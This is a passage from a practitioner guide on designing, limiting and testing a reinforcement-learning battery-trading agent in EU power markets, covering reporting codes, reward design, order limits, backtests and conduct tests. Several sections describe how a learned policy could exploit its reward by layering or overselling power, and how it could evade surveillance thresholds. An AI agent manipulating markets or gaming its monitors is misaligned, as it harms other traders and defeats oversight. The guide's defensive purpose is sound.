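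The code will let supervisors separate an agent's orders from those of the firm's traders and other algorithms. If the example agent engaged in layering, its buy orders, its sale and the cancellations would carry the same code. Supervisors could also calculate an order-to-trade ratio for each algorithm, and look for firms that report codes without having given notice of their algorithmic trading.

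The code will not show why the agent placed an order, and it may not show which policy was in use. The regulation does not define when a changed algorithm becomes a new one, and leaves the technical details to ACER's reporting manual. ACER consulted on a draft until June 2026. The draft did not require a unique code for each combination of model parameters, which Eurelectric welcomed. Under that approach, the example agent could keep one code through a year of weekly retraining. ACER's *REMIT reporting guidance* lists the final manual, version 8.0, with a date of 29 October 2026. Firms should base their rules for new codes on the final text, not the draft.

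Financial exchanges already collect more detail. According to Eurex's *MiFID II/MiFIR order flagging requirements* (2026), members of this derivatives exchange have had to submit information on substantial updates to their algorithms since 9 November 2026. Eurex's upload format has separate statuses for new algorithms, substantial updates, changes of responsible person and deletions. For new and substantially updated algorithms, it also records that the algorithm was tested and in which environment.

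A stable code is probably more useful to supervisors than a new code for every retraining, provided that the firm's internal records link the code to the policy version in use at any moment. If the agent began layering on a Friday and continued after a Monday retraining, a new code would split the pattern between two codes. A single code keeps the pattern together, but supervisors cannot tell from the data that the policy changed on Monday. ACER can ask for additional information about reported data, and the firm could then identify the version.

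### Who receives what

The table shows what each group normally receives about an agent that trades on an EU exchange.

| Information | The public | The exchange | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outage likely to move prices | A message on an inside information platform, normally within an hour | The public message | The public message and the platform's data |
| An erroneous order | A message, if the error is inside information | The order itself, and a direct notice if the exchange's rules require one | The public message and the exchange's data on the order |
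| Orders and trades | Prices and volumes, without the firm's name | Full details | Full details from the exchange within two working days |
| The algorithm identifier | Nothing | The code, from 29 October 2027 | The code, through the exchange |
| Strategy, limits and tests | Nothing | Whatever its rules require | A description, if the national regulator asks |
| The policy version and the reasons for an order | Nothing | Nothing routinely | Only on request |

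Firms have good reason to keep their strategies secret. A competitor that knew when the example agent had to recharge its battery could raise its own prices just beforehand. Disclosing them could also harm customers, because competitors that know each other's strategies can collude more easily.

A plain algorithm code poses little risk to this secrecy. The public never sees the code, and an analyst could learn far more from the agent's orders, all of which the exchange already has. The draft manual also required a prefix showing the algorithm's general purpose, such as asset management or risk management. Eurelectric objected that the prefix would be of little use to supervisors and that these purposes overlap. The association has an interest in lighter reporting, but the example agent supports its point about overlap, because the agent both manages a battery and trades on price differences.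 The prefix might help a supervisor notice an algorithm that behaves oddly for its stated purpose. However, firms would choose the labels themselves, and any retraining can change a policy so that its label no longer fits.

Secrecy is a much weaker argument against describing the strategy to the national regulator, which can demand a description under Article 5a. This can be awkward for a firm that buys its agent, because the vendor may treat the design as a trade secret. Before signing, the firm should make sure it will be able to get the description and give it to the regulator.

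## Setting the agent's objective and limits

A national regulator can demand a description of the agent's strategy and limits. This is easiest to write before training starts, when the developers have to decide what the policy should maximise and what it must never do. A description written then is also better evidence of the firm's intentions than one written after something has gone wrong.

### What to write down before training

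The best-practice report from Nord Pool recommends a description in layman's terms of what an algorithm is intended to do, for which products, on which markets and how it works. The report asks for it at the approval stage, which is late for a learning agent, because training has by then turned the developers' choices into behaviour. For the example agent, the specification might begin like this:

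> The agent earns money by charging the battery when power is cheap and discharging it when power is expensive. It trades quarter-hour intraday products in one bidding zone on one exchange. It may submit, reprice and cancel orders. It may not trade to move a price, sell power the battery cannot deliver, or declare an outage.

The physical constraints come next: 50 MW in either direction, 100 MWh of storage, the energy lost in charging and discharging, and the number of full cycles the battery's warranty allows. *Multi-market value-stacking* (Hendrickx, Pavirani and Develder, 2026) simulates a 10 MW Belgian battery that loses 10% of the energy each way and may run 420 full cycles a year. A battery with those losses returns 8.1 MWh for every 10 MWh it buys, so power bought at €80 per MWh has to sell for about €99 to break even. A policy trained without the energy losses would sell it at €90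 and lose money.

The specification should also list the policy's inputs, including how many levels of the order book it reads. Nord Pool has recommended reducing the message load on the shared European intraday platform by cutting the order book to 20 levels and, if that is not enough, to as few as 5. A policy that had learned to rely on deeper levels would lose part of its input when the cut took effect.

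A short list of permitted actions makes the agent easier to test. The Belgian agent can only charge, discharge or do nothing. The example agent also chooses prices, and every extra choice gives it more ways to do something its developers did not expect.

### A simple reward and what it leaves out

The reward is the score that training maximises. A simple one for the example agent, for each quarter-hour t, is

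$$r_t = \text{trading revenue}_t - w\,x_t - \text{imbalance cost}_t$$

where trading revenue is sales minus purchases, x is the energy in MWh that the battery charges or discharges, and w is the cost of battery wear, set here at €10 per MWh. If the agent sells 5 MWh at €120 and delivers it, the reward is €600 − €50 = €550. If the battery breaks down and the imbalance price is €300, the reward is €600 − €1,500 = −€900. Training adds up the rewards over many days, so the policy can learn to accept a negative reward for charging at night in return for a larger positive one in the evening.

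The formula rewards selling power that the battery does not have. If the market price is €120/MWh and the imbalance price is €90/MWh, selling 12.5 MWh from an empty battery earns €375. The Bundesnetzagentur fined two traders for offering unavailable power in 2019, and this reward would encourage a policy to do the same.

The formula doesn't cover market conduct either. A misleading buy order that raises the price of the agent's own sale adds to revenue. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded bidding agents only for profit in a simulated market with five generating companies. The companies would have earned a total of £6,900 a day by bidding at cost, but they earned £395,000 a day with the learned bids.

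The value of the wear term is hard to choose. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, tested several controllers on a simulated 2.5 MW, 10 MWh battery using New York prices from 2020 and counting wear at $10 per MWh. In the spring, when price differences were small, a conventional optimiser that planned from price forecasts and ignored wear lost $686 per two-week window. A similar optimiser that included wear made $23 per window, mostly by leaving the battery idle, and moved less than 3 MWh in that time. At a much lower wear cost, the first optimiser's trading might have been the better choice.

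A fixed cost per MWh also does not account for the timing of wear. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, Holtorf and Shin (2026) point out that revenue arrives within minutes or hours, while the cost of wear appears over years. They also cite figures showing that two-hour batteries in Texas and Australia, the same type as the example battery, earned nearly half their revenue on the best 10% of days. Wear on an ordinary day therefore costs more than it seems if it shortens the battery's life by one of those days. Holtorf and Shin calculate in advance what the battery's remaining life is worth at each level of health and charge, and subtract the lost value from each decision's revenue. In backtests, this improved cumulative returns by at least 10% over the benchmarks.

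Two smaller gaps in the reward are easy to overlook. If each simulated training day ends at midnight, the policy learns to empty the battery by then, because leftover energy earns nothing. When comparing reserve bids, Hendrickx and colleagues avoid a similar distortion by assigning a value to the energy left at the end of each four-hour block. The reward also doesn't account for risk. A strategy that makes €1,000 a day but loses €200,000 once a year averages about €450 a day, so training selects it over one that reliably makes €400 a day.

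The agent's reward should leave out profits from the firm's gas plant and from any contracts tied to a price index, because rewarding those profits could teach the agent to manipulate prices.

### Three ways to impose a rule

The firm wants the agent never to sell more than the battery can deliver. The developers could penalize violations in the reward, make the rule a constraint during training, or check each order outside the policy.

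A penalty of €40 for each undeliverable MWh would remove the incentive in the example above, where overselling gained €30 per MWh. But on an evening when the gap between the market price and the imbalance price is €200, overselling still earns €160 per MWh after the penalty. The policy will break the rule whenever doing so earns more than the penalty. If the penalty were raised to €10,000, one battery fault in the simulator could outweigh months of profit, and the policy might learn to hardly trade at all. The penalty is also not charged in live trading, where it affects orders only through what the policy learned in training.

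The second method separates the rule from the profit. Its usual mathematical form is a constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which each action affects the next situation and the policy has to stay within a budget for breaches:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

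Here π is the policy, 𝔼 is the average over possible market outcomes, and γ is a factor of at most 1 that can give later periods less weight. The cost c is the amount of undeliverable power sold in each of the T periods, and b is the budget. If J_r and J_c stand for the two sums, a common way to solve the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big)$$

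where λ acts as a penalty that adjusts itself. Training raises λ while the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it when the policy is within it, so the developers choose an acceptable amount of overselling instead of guessing a price for it.

But the constraint applies only on average. With a budget of 1 MWh a day and no discounting, a policy could oversell nothing for nine days and 10 MWh on the tenth, and still comply. A budget of zero rules this out in theory, but training doesn't always produce a policy that meets it. In a simulated grid with 54 generators, Pan and colleagues compared a policy trained only to cut operating costs with one that also had adjustable penalties. The first overloaded power lines in 36% of evaluations and the second in 6%, but the second had daily operating costs of £3.50 million, compared with £1.58 million for the first. When the researchers lowered the capacity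 of the lines, the second policy's overload rate rose to 16%. The task was grid control rather than battery trading, but a firm that needs a rule to hold every time should expect the same difficulty.

A check outside the policy blocks any order that breaches a limit, so the order earns nothing and there is no profit to weigh against the breach. If the agent tries to sell 12.5 MWh from an empty battery, the check stops the order whether the price is €120 or €10,000. This holds only while the check is running and has correct data.

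Chen and colleagues measured how much their trained battery policy depended on such checks. One layer, a mask, removed impossible actions before the policy chose, and a second replaced any impossible choice with a feasible one. With both in place, the policy broke no physical limits in the tests. With only the mask off, the policy chose an impossible action about 2,260 times in the spring test, roughly a third of its decisions, and the second layer corrected every one. With both layers off, it changed output faster than allowed about 23 times, so it had evidently not learned the limits itself. The second layer never had to act while the mask was working, so a firm can only find out whether its backup works by switching off the first layer in a test.

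Even with these safeguards, the learned policy earned less in both test periods than the forecast-based optimiser that included wear. In the spring it earned $18 per window against the optimiser's $23, although this gap was smaller than the variation between training runs. A firm should make the same comparison before taking on the extra work of validating a learned policy.

The methods also work well together. Hendrickx and colleagues combined a mask, an override that corrected the battery's charge when it left the permitted range, and a penalty each time the override acted, which discourages the policy from relying on it. They used only a penalty for the daily cycle limit, and the agent stayed within that limit. Varying the battery's reserve commitments through the day raised simulated profit by 7.56%, though the researchers chose those commitments with hindsight. For the example agent,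 the rule on undeliverable power needs an outside check, but a penalty is enough for a preference such as sending fewer messages.

### Limits on every order

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires investment firms to use price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and message limits. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person re-enables it. These rules don't bind a firm that trades only spot power, but Nord Pool's report recommends several of them and adds limits on positions, on the number of products and venues, and on the order-to-trade ratio. The table gives plausible starting values for the example agent.

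| Control | Limit for the example agent |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Within €60 per MWh of the average price of the past hour's trades in that product |
| Maximum order volume | 12.5 MWh, which is 50 MW for a quarter-hour |
| Maximum order value | €3,000 |
| Position limit | 12.5 MWh sold or bought per quarter-hour, counting open orders, with the planned charge always between 0 and 100 MWh |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 30 over the day, once the agent has sent 100 messages |
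| Message limit | 60 per minute across all products |

The software needs the 100-message threshold because the ratio means little early in the day, when the agent may have sent ten messages and made no trades. The message limit would have allowed 300 messages in the five minutes when Axpo sent more than 20,000.

ESMA's briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader as an order approaches a limit. Nord Pool's report describes a tool that is a soft block by ESMA's definition, because it flags an order, such as 200 MW entered for a 20 MW plant, but lets the trader confirm it. A soft block works for a trader at a screen, but there may be nobody to read the warning when an agent trades at night, so the agent's main limits should be hard blocks.

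### Tracing an order for 500 megawatts

Suppose someone enters the battery's power as 500 MW instead of 50 in the settings file that the policy reads. The agent tries to sell 500 MW, or 125 MWh, at €100 when recent trades average €120.

The price is within the €60 to €180 collar, so the order passes the first check. It then exceeds the volume limit by a factor of ten. Without that limit, the order would fail the value limit (125 MWh at €100 is €12,500) and then the position limit. The message limit and the order-to-trade ratio would not catch it, since it is only one message.

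If the volume and position limits took their values from the same settings file, they would both allow 125 MWh. Only the value limit, which is set separately in euros, would stop the order. The limits should therefore come from a source that neither the policy nor its training software can change, such as the battery's technical documents. The same reasoning applies to a limit based on a forecast that the policy also uses.

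The software could also split the sale into ten orders of 12.5 MWh. Each is worth €1,250 and passes the volume and value limits. The position limit still blocks the second order, provided it counts the first as soon as the agent sends it. This is why RTS 6 requires firms to count sent orders towards their limits immediately. ESMA also expects firms to check the total of a split order as well as its parts.

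The firm also has to decide what to do with an order that fails a limit check. Trimming made sense in the earlier example, where the control cut the agent's order from 15 MWh to 12.5 MWh. But an order ten times too large suggests a fault, and trimming it would let the agent keep trading at the maximum size allowed. A reasonable rule is to trim orders up to 25% over the limit, and to reject anything larger and suspend the agent until someone has found the cause. RTS 6 lets the firm submit a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

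### Choosing the values

Physical limits are easy to set because the battery cannot deliver more than 12.5 MWh in a quarter-hour. Price, value and message limits require judgement. ESMA expects the trading, risk and compliance teams to set them jointly, with support from IT, and to document the reasons using quantitative data. The firm could replay last year's prices and count how many legitimate orders would have been blocked by price collars of €60, €100 and €200.

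ESMA also asks firms to consider the risks of signals that come from reinforcement learning and neural networks. For the example agent, the firm should therefore base limits on what the strategy needs, not only on how the current policy behaves. If the agent has never sent more than 20 messages a minute, a limit of 25 could still be too low for next Monday's policy, because the strategy might require 40. The new policy might also send 40 when the strategy doesn't require it.

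Firms should record how often each limit blocks an order, as ESMA expects investment firms to do. If the position limit blocked three orders in the week before a retraining and 40 in the week after, the new policy behaves differently from the old one, even though every order that reached the market was within limits. Nord Pool suggests approving limits as a range, which lets the desk adjust them in response to such figures without repeating the whole approval.

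The exchange and the clearing house, which guarantees payment between buyers and sellers, also set limits. The European clearing house ECC (2026) lists cash limits for continuous power trading on EPEX SPOT. The energy exchange EEX sets order-to-trade limits, which under its *OTR Implementation Regulation* (2025) take account of each market's liquidity and volatility. In Britain, the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires financial trading venues to run price collars and value and volume limits. ESMA warns investment firms not to rely solely on a venue's controls. Power traders have reason for the same caution, because the Finnish offer of 5,787 MW reached the auction and an exchange cannot easily know that a particular firm's battery is empty.

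### Where order limits fail

Each of these controls checks an order's size, price or frequency, and none can reveal why the agent placed it. Suppose the agent tries layering with a single buy order for 50 MW at €117, which it cancels after selling its own 12.5 MWh. The buy order is within the collar and worth €1,462.50, and the battery has room for the energy. The agent has sent three messages for one trade, so its order-to-trade ratio is 3, the same as for the honest sale of 5 MWh at the beginning.

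The firm could block this version by allowing only one open order per product. A battery can usually operate under that limit because it is either charging or discharging. The agent could still place the misleading order in the product for the next quarter-hour, whose price tends to move with the first. Two of the firm's agents could also produce the pattern together, one buying and one selling, while each stays within its own limits. Nord Pool's report therefore recommends assessing whether a firm's strategies could combine to send misleading signals. Detecting such patterns requires software that compares orders over time and across products.

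Tight limits can also block trades that the firm and the market need. If a large power station fails and the price jumps from €120 to €400 within minutes, the past hour's average may still be €150, which puts the top of the collar at €210. The agent then cannot sell at €400, and the order would also exceed the €3,000 value limit. For 12.5 MWh, the firm gives up as much as €5,000 in revenue, and the market loses 50 MW of supply when it is short of power. Because batteries earn so much of their revenue on a few volatile days, a collar that blocks only one order in a thousand could still be expensive.

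A one-sided collar, which blocks only sales at too low a price and purchases at too high a price, would solve part of the problem. The agent could then sell at €400 if the firm also raised the value limit. But if the battery failed and the agent needed to buy back power it had already sold, the collar would still block the purchase and leave the firm to pay the imbalance price. ESMA considers it good practice to update limits during the day as market conditions change, where feasible. If the firm updates the collar this way, the reference price should exclude the agent's own trades, because otherwise an agent that pushed the price up would also raise its own limit. A simpler option is a wider collar that risk and compliance have approved in advance for price spikes, which a person on the desk can switch to in seconds.

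## Testing a policy before it trades

Order limits stop trades that are too large or too far from the market price, but a policy can lose money or mislead the market while staying within them, so the firm has to test how each new policy behaves. Nord Pool's report recommends testing in an environment separate from the live trading system. It makes sense to run the quickest tests first, since simulating a year of trading is a waste of time if the software cannot cancel an order. The example agent's firm first checks the connection to the exchange. It then replays past markets, simulates a market that reacts, tries the policy in stress cases and looks for prohibited conduct.

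### Conformance with the exchange's systems

A conformance test checks that the firm's software and the exchange's systems handle each other's messages correctly. Testers connect the software to a test version of the exchange and submit, amend and cancel orders. Nord Pool's report recommends this test for firms that connect directly rather than through third-party software the exchange has already approved.

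Unusual sequences of messages deserve the most attention. Suppose the agent cancels an offer to deliver 50 MW for a quarter-hour, but a buyer takes 20 MW before the cancellation arrives. The software must record a sale of 5 MWh. If it records nothing, the agent may offer another 12.5 MWh, although the battery can deliver only 7.5 MWh more in that quarter-hour. The position limit would not catch the mistake if it relied on the same record.

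The test should also cover the exchange's timetable. In Germany, firms can trade nationally until 30 minutes before delivery, and then only within one of four grid areas until five minutes before (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal, 2026, *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets*). The software must therefore account for what happens at 17:30 to an open order for 18:00 delivery. Nord Pool's report suggests testing interruptions too, because maintenance and intraday auctions sometimes halt continuous trading.

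Retraining does not change the connection software, so the firm does not need to repeat every conformance test each week. It should repeat them when the software or the exchange's systems change, or when a new policy sends a type of order that earlier policies never sent.

### Replaying past markets

A replay, or back-test, runs the policy on historical market data, and its result depends heavily on how detailed those data are. *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) describes a replay that prices all continuous trading at an index, the average price of trades in a product's last trading hour. This is quick to calculate, but there may have been no offer of 12.5 MWh at that price.

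Schaurecker, Wozabal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency intraday trading for battery storages*, replayed the full German order book for 2021, with 240.4 million order submissions and changes. When the simulated battery accepted an order, they removed that order from the book so that the battery could not trade against it twice. In the same replay, they tested a strategy that planned with average prices and found that it systematically overestimated how much it could buy and sell. Their own fastest strategy earned over 36% more than the average-price strategy, although part of that advantage came from reacting more quickly.

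The replay should also include delays, because assuming instant execution can overstate profit. Schaurecker and colleagues assumed that an order took 200 milliseconds to reach the market, plus the time needed to calculate it. About 7% of orders arrived too late, which by a rough estimate reduced profit by 6% to 7%.

The main weakness of a replay, however detailed, is that past prices do not respond to the agent's orders. Suppose the example agent offers 50 MW at €120 when the lowest historical offer was €121. A buyer later paid €121, so the replay treats the agent's cheaper power as sold to that buyer. In reality, the seller at €121 might have cut its price to €119 as soon as the agent's offer appeared. Schaurecker and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their battery only accepts existing offers and never leaves its own orders in the book. The example agent does leave orders in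 the book, so its replay results are less reliable.

The error probably grows with battery size. Even with other traders' behaviour fixed, Schaurecker and colleagues found that yearly profit per MWh of storage fell from €27,300 for a 5 MWh two-hour battery to €23,900 for a 40 MWh one, because larger trades used up the best offers. The example battery is larger still, at 100 MWh, and other traders would also respond to its orders.

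Layering earns nothing in a replay, so a policy that has learned to layer may look the same in the profit figures as one that has not.

### Leaked data and lucky candidates

Replay results overstate a policy's performance if the policy has used information that was not available at the time. This can easily happen by accident in electricity markets because trading days overlap. Hirsch and colleagues choose their strategy's settings each day from the results of the previous 30 days. Trading for tomorrow opens at 15:00 today, so today's results already contain some of tomorrow's prices. The researchers therefore leave a full day between those 30 days and the day they test.

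Forecasts are another common source of leaks. *Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control for Intraday Electricity Trading by Renewable Producers* (2026) uses a moving average of actual prices as its price forecast, which keeps the forecast close to the actual price. A firm that copied this method would have to ensure that each average ended before the decision that used it. Weather data need similar care, because a database that keeps only the latest version of each forecast will give the policy at 16:40 a forecast issued at 17:30.

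Testers can check for such leaks by picking a thousand past decisions, deleting all data that became available after each one, and running the policy again. If any order changes, the policy used data that was not available when it made the original decision. This check does not detect whether the policy was trained on the test period, so the test period must come after the training period.

That rule is hard to apply to weekly retraining. If developers train a policy on data up to Sunday and want to release it on Monday, there is no later data to test it on. They can instead test the training procedure. They go back a year, train a policy on the data available then, test it on the following week, and repeat this for all 52 weeks. Abate and colleagues used a version of this method with four six-month test periods. The results show how well the procedure usually works, but Monday's policy could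 still be worse than usual, so it needs its own simulation and conduct tests.

Results also overstate performance when developers try many candidates and report the best. Suppose they train 20 policies that are exactly as good as the current one and compare them with it over 250 days. If the daily difference in earnings between each policy and the current one varies independently with a standard deviation of €1,000, the best of the 20 will on average appear to earn €118 a day more, or about €43,000 a year, through luck alone.

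Hirsch and colleagues avoided hindsight by choosing settings using only past results, then compared profits with those of the same strategy without forecasts. Forecasts raised profit by 1% to 27% for two-hour batteries and by 13% to 42% for four-hour ones, but lowered it for one-hour batteries. The best fixed setting for each duration would have earned slightly more, but nobody could have identified it in advance. Developers should record every candidate they try, including discarded ones, so that a reviewer can judge how much of the selected candidate's advantage might be luck.

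### How learned policies perform on new data

Market conditions during the test period can decide whether a policy passes. Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *MARS-DA*, trained agents to sell the output of a simulated 100 MW gas plant, using 2018 to 2021 prices from PJM, a large US electricity market. In the 2022 test, a standard learning agent returned $67.6 million, the most of the five methods compared, and its largest fall from a peak was 6.8%. In the test from September 2024 to September 2025, it returned only $1.5 million, and its largest fall from a peak was 60%.

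The change in the market explains part of this, since all the methods earned far less in the later period and a conventional optimiser without learning did about as badly as the learning agent. The paper's proposed design, which blends a cautious agent with a speculative one, limited its largest fall to 8%. The paper gives inconsistent 2022 figures for this design, so small differences between methods are unreliable, but the gap between 8% and 60% is large. A firm that had tested only on 2022 would probably have chosen the agent with the highest return.

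Simple alternatives sometimes do better on new data. For a 10 MW solar plant, Abate and colleagues' policies reduced imbalance costs by an average of €19,900 a year in 2023 and 2024. The reductions were 13% to 38% of what perfect foresight would have achieved, depending on the zone. A simple rule that traded each change in the production forecast saved €29,400, but its results varied much more and were poor when the forecasts were biased. A third method, which imitated the best trades of the training period, worked well only when the market resembled the 2022 energy crisis.

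In *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026), a learned policy controlled a battery at a commercial site in Portugal to reduce the electricity bill. Instead, it raised the 2023 bill by €1,284 compared with having no battery. A controller that simply assumed recent patterns would continue achieved nearly all the possible savings.

Schaurecker and colleagues had better results with much less learning. They added one adjustable number to a conventional strategy to reduce its trading in products with a wide gap between bids and offers, and refitted that number each month to the previous month's data. On data not yet used for fitting, the strategy earned €376,000 over the year, 8.4% more than the €347,000 it earned without the adjustment. One adjustable number leaves little room for fitting accidental patterns, unlike the thousands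 that a neural network may have.

These studies all used historical data and placed no live orders, so they cannot show how far live profits fall short of tested ones. A firm that already trades can measure this gap by replaying the previous week each Monday with the policy that was live at the time. If the replay gives €40,000 and the agent earned €31,000, the replay overstated profit by €9,000. After a few months of these comparisons, the firm will know roughly how much to deduct from a new policy's replay results.

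### Judging a new policy from the old one's logs

The agent's trading logs show something that a replay cannot, namely how other traders really responded to its orders. Off-policy evaluation uses the logs of an old policy to estimate what a new one would have earned. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to days on which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives an estimator that can be written as

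$$\hat{V}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^i$$

where n is the number of logged days and H the number of decisions per day. In each situation s, the old policy took an action a and received a reward r. Each fraction divides the new policy's probability of taking that action by the old policy's. If the old policy would offer power at €120 in 40% of such situations and the new one in 60%, the fraction is 1.5. The formula multiplies all the day's fractions together and uses the product as the weight for that day's profit.

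The multiplication is also the method's weakness. Suppose the agent makes 96 decisions a day, one for each quarter-hour product, and the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action. The day's weight is then 1.1⁹⁶, or about 9,400. If the ratio is 0.9 instead, the weight is about 0.00004. If 99 logged days have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 9,400, the estimate depends almost entirely on that one day, even though the firm has 100 days of logs.

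The estimate is correct on average, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions and is hard to measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a test with 100,000 simulated episodes in which the measured variance was lower for 64 steps than for 32. The true variance cannot fall like this, but the episodes with the largest weights were so rare that the sample missed them. A small calculated margin of error is therefore not enough reason for a firm to trust an estimate.

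The method also requires that the old policy could have taken any action the new one might take, as *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) states. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the ratios can become infinite if the old policy does not vary its actions, and basic importance sampling works only for new policies very close to the old one. If the example agent's old policy always offered power at the same price in a given situation, its logs contain no evidence about how any other price would have performed in that situation.

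One alternative avoids the long product by comparing how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the two policies. It works if the recorded situation includes everything that affects what happens next, which is doubtful in an order book because competitors' plans are hidden.

The logs are more practical for comparing prices on single orders. The firm could let the live agent vary its offer price at random by up to €1, within its limits, and record the probability of choosing each price. It could then estimate how a different pricing rule would affect each order's immediate revenue, using one ratio at a time instead of 96. This would not show how a cheap sale at noon affects the energy available in the evening, so it cannot replace a test of the whole policy.

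### Simulating a market that reacts

The firm needs a simulated market to see how other traders might respond to orders that the old policy never placed. The simplest version replays historical orders and adds a few algorithms that can react. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) did this for shares, with a learning agent and a second agent that traded on simulated social media posts. The two could affect each other only through their orders. Adding the second agent raised the learning agent's profit by about 2.5%, while the second agent lost about $28, several times what it had been earning. The second agent would not have made this loss in a market without a learning agent. The researchers took these results as further confirmation that the learning agent exploits whatever information the order book contains.

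In a fuller simulation, algorithms represent all the important traders. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) placed 48 copies of a 50 MW battery, 2.4 GW in total, in a model power system. The example agent's firm could use a similar set-up to test what happens when many batteries follow the same strategy. A policy that profits from selling at 18:00 when one battery uses it may earn very little if 47 others sell in the same quarter-hour.

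Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, propose two checks on whether simulated traders have learned to bid well. They criticise most earlier studies for relying on training curves that have levelled off, which do not show this. With a single learning agent, they calculate the highest profit it could have earned and measure the shortfall, which was 3.26% for their method. With several agents, they freeze all but one and train that one again to see how much more it could earn. This gain, called exploitability, was at most 1.27% and averaged about 0.2%.

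Low exploitability suggests that no agent could gain much by changing its strategy alone. However, the figure will be too low if the retraining fails to find the best strategy. Low exploitability also does not show that real traders behave like the simulated ones, which may have settled into strategies that no actual firm uses.

Simulators often use shortcuts to run faster, and these can be checked more directly. Abate and colleagues trained their policies with a fast formula instead of a full optimisation of each trade. On days with meaningful profits, the formula explained an average of 68% of the variation in the optimisation's results, ranging from 52% to 89% across zones. It tended to underestimate profits on the most profitable days. Both calculations used the same market data, so the comparison tests the shortcut but not the assumptions about the market.

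The firm can test those assumptions against its own logs. Suppose the highest competing bid typically rises by €0.80 within a minute after the live agent posts a 50 MW buy order, but by only €0.10 in the simulator. The simulator would then understate the cost of buying. It would also understate the profit from layering, so a policy could pass the conduct tests in the simulator and still learn or use layering in the real market. Some of the real rise may have other causes, such as news that prompted both the agent and its competitors to buy. The firm can allow for this by comparing the rise with price changes at similar moments when the agent did not post an order.

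### Stress cases

Historical data contain few extreme days, so testers also have to create difficult situations, such as the heavy message loads that RTS 6 requires investment firms to test. Linklaters reports that ESMA's briefing also discusses testing the full trading cycle, from generating an order to processing the completed trade. A load test is useful for the example agent's firm too, because although the agent sends at most 60 messages a minute, the German order book received an average of 7.6 orders per second in 2021. If the software falls behind when the market is busy, the policy will trade on old prices.

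Nord Pool's report suggests other scenarios to test, such as stressed markets and faults that might make an algorithm multiply an erroneous order. The table adapts these to the example agent and adds cases from earlier sections.

| Stress case | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| The price jumps from €120 to €400 in five minutes | The agent stays within its limits and alerts the desk when they block a profitable sale |
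| A forecast arrives a thousand times too high | The software rejects it and suspends the agent |
| The connection fails while the agent has 50 MW on offer | The agent sends no new orders until it has confirmed what it sold |
| The exchange shows only five levels of the order book | The policy's orders stay close to those it places with the full book |
| The battery fails at 17:20 after the agent has sold 12.5 MWh for 18:00 | The agent sells nothing more and alerts the desk |
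| The clocks change, so the day has 92 or 100 quarter-hours | Every order has the correct delivery period |
| The exchange rejects an order | The agent does not resend it repeatedly |

The firm should decide which results are acceptable before running the tests. Otherwise its reviewers may be tempted to find a reason why a strange result is harmless.

Learned policies need to be tested for sensitivity to small input changes, which is less important for hand-written rules. Testers change an input slightly, for example by raising the highest bid from €118.00 to €118.01, and compare the agent's orders before and after. Such a change may reasonably switch the agent from waiting to selling. But if the agent switches from selling 12.5 MWh to buying 12.5 MWh, the policy may have learned an accidental pattern. Running this test on thousands of recorded situations shows where the policy is unstable,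 and a trader can then look at the worst examples.

The stress tests should also include whole periods of unusual prices. Average imbalance prices in the Nordic countries exceeded €200 per MWh during the energy crisis and fell to about €40 in 2024. A policy that will trade through the coming winter should be tested on both periods.

### Testing for prohibited conduct

The most direct conduct test applies the firm's surveillance rules to the orders the policy places in simulation. A layering rule might flag each time the agent has at least 25 MWh of unfilled orders on one side of the book, trades on the other side, and cancels the unfilled orders within a minute. If the approved baseline triggers this rule four times in 10,000 simulated product sessions and the new policy triggers it 60 times, someone should examine those 60 cases before the policy proceeds.

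Developers should not use all of these rules in training, or the policy may learn to cancel orders after 61 seconds and pass the test while still misleading the market. Compliance can prevent this by withholding some rules from the developers and changing the thresholds from time to time.

A second test checks whether the agent profits from orders it cancels. Testers run the reactive simulation and record every order. They remove the orders the agent cancelled before anyone accepted them, keep its other orders the same, and run the simulation again with the same random events. In the earlier layering example, the sale brings in €1,512.50 in the first run and €1,475 in the second, so the cancelled orders added €37.50 to the agent's revenue.

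A policy that does not manipulate the market should gain little from its cancelled orders. If it offers power at €120, finds no buyer and lowers the price to €119, removing the first offer from the test run will usually make little difference to its profit. A consistent profit from cancelled orders over thousands of runs is a strong warning sign of manipulation, but not proof, because a genuine buy order later withdrawn for good reason can also move the price.

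Nord Pool's report also recommends considering how an algorithm interacts with others with similar or opposing strategies. Suppose two copies of the example agent compete to sell, and each undercuts the other by €1. After sixty amendments, the price has fallen from €120 to €60. Testers can see whether the agents stop at a sensible price or only when the price collar blocks them. They can use the same set-up to look for signs of collusion, by forcing one copy to lower its prices and watching whether the other punishes it.

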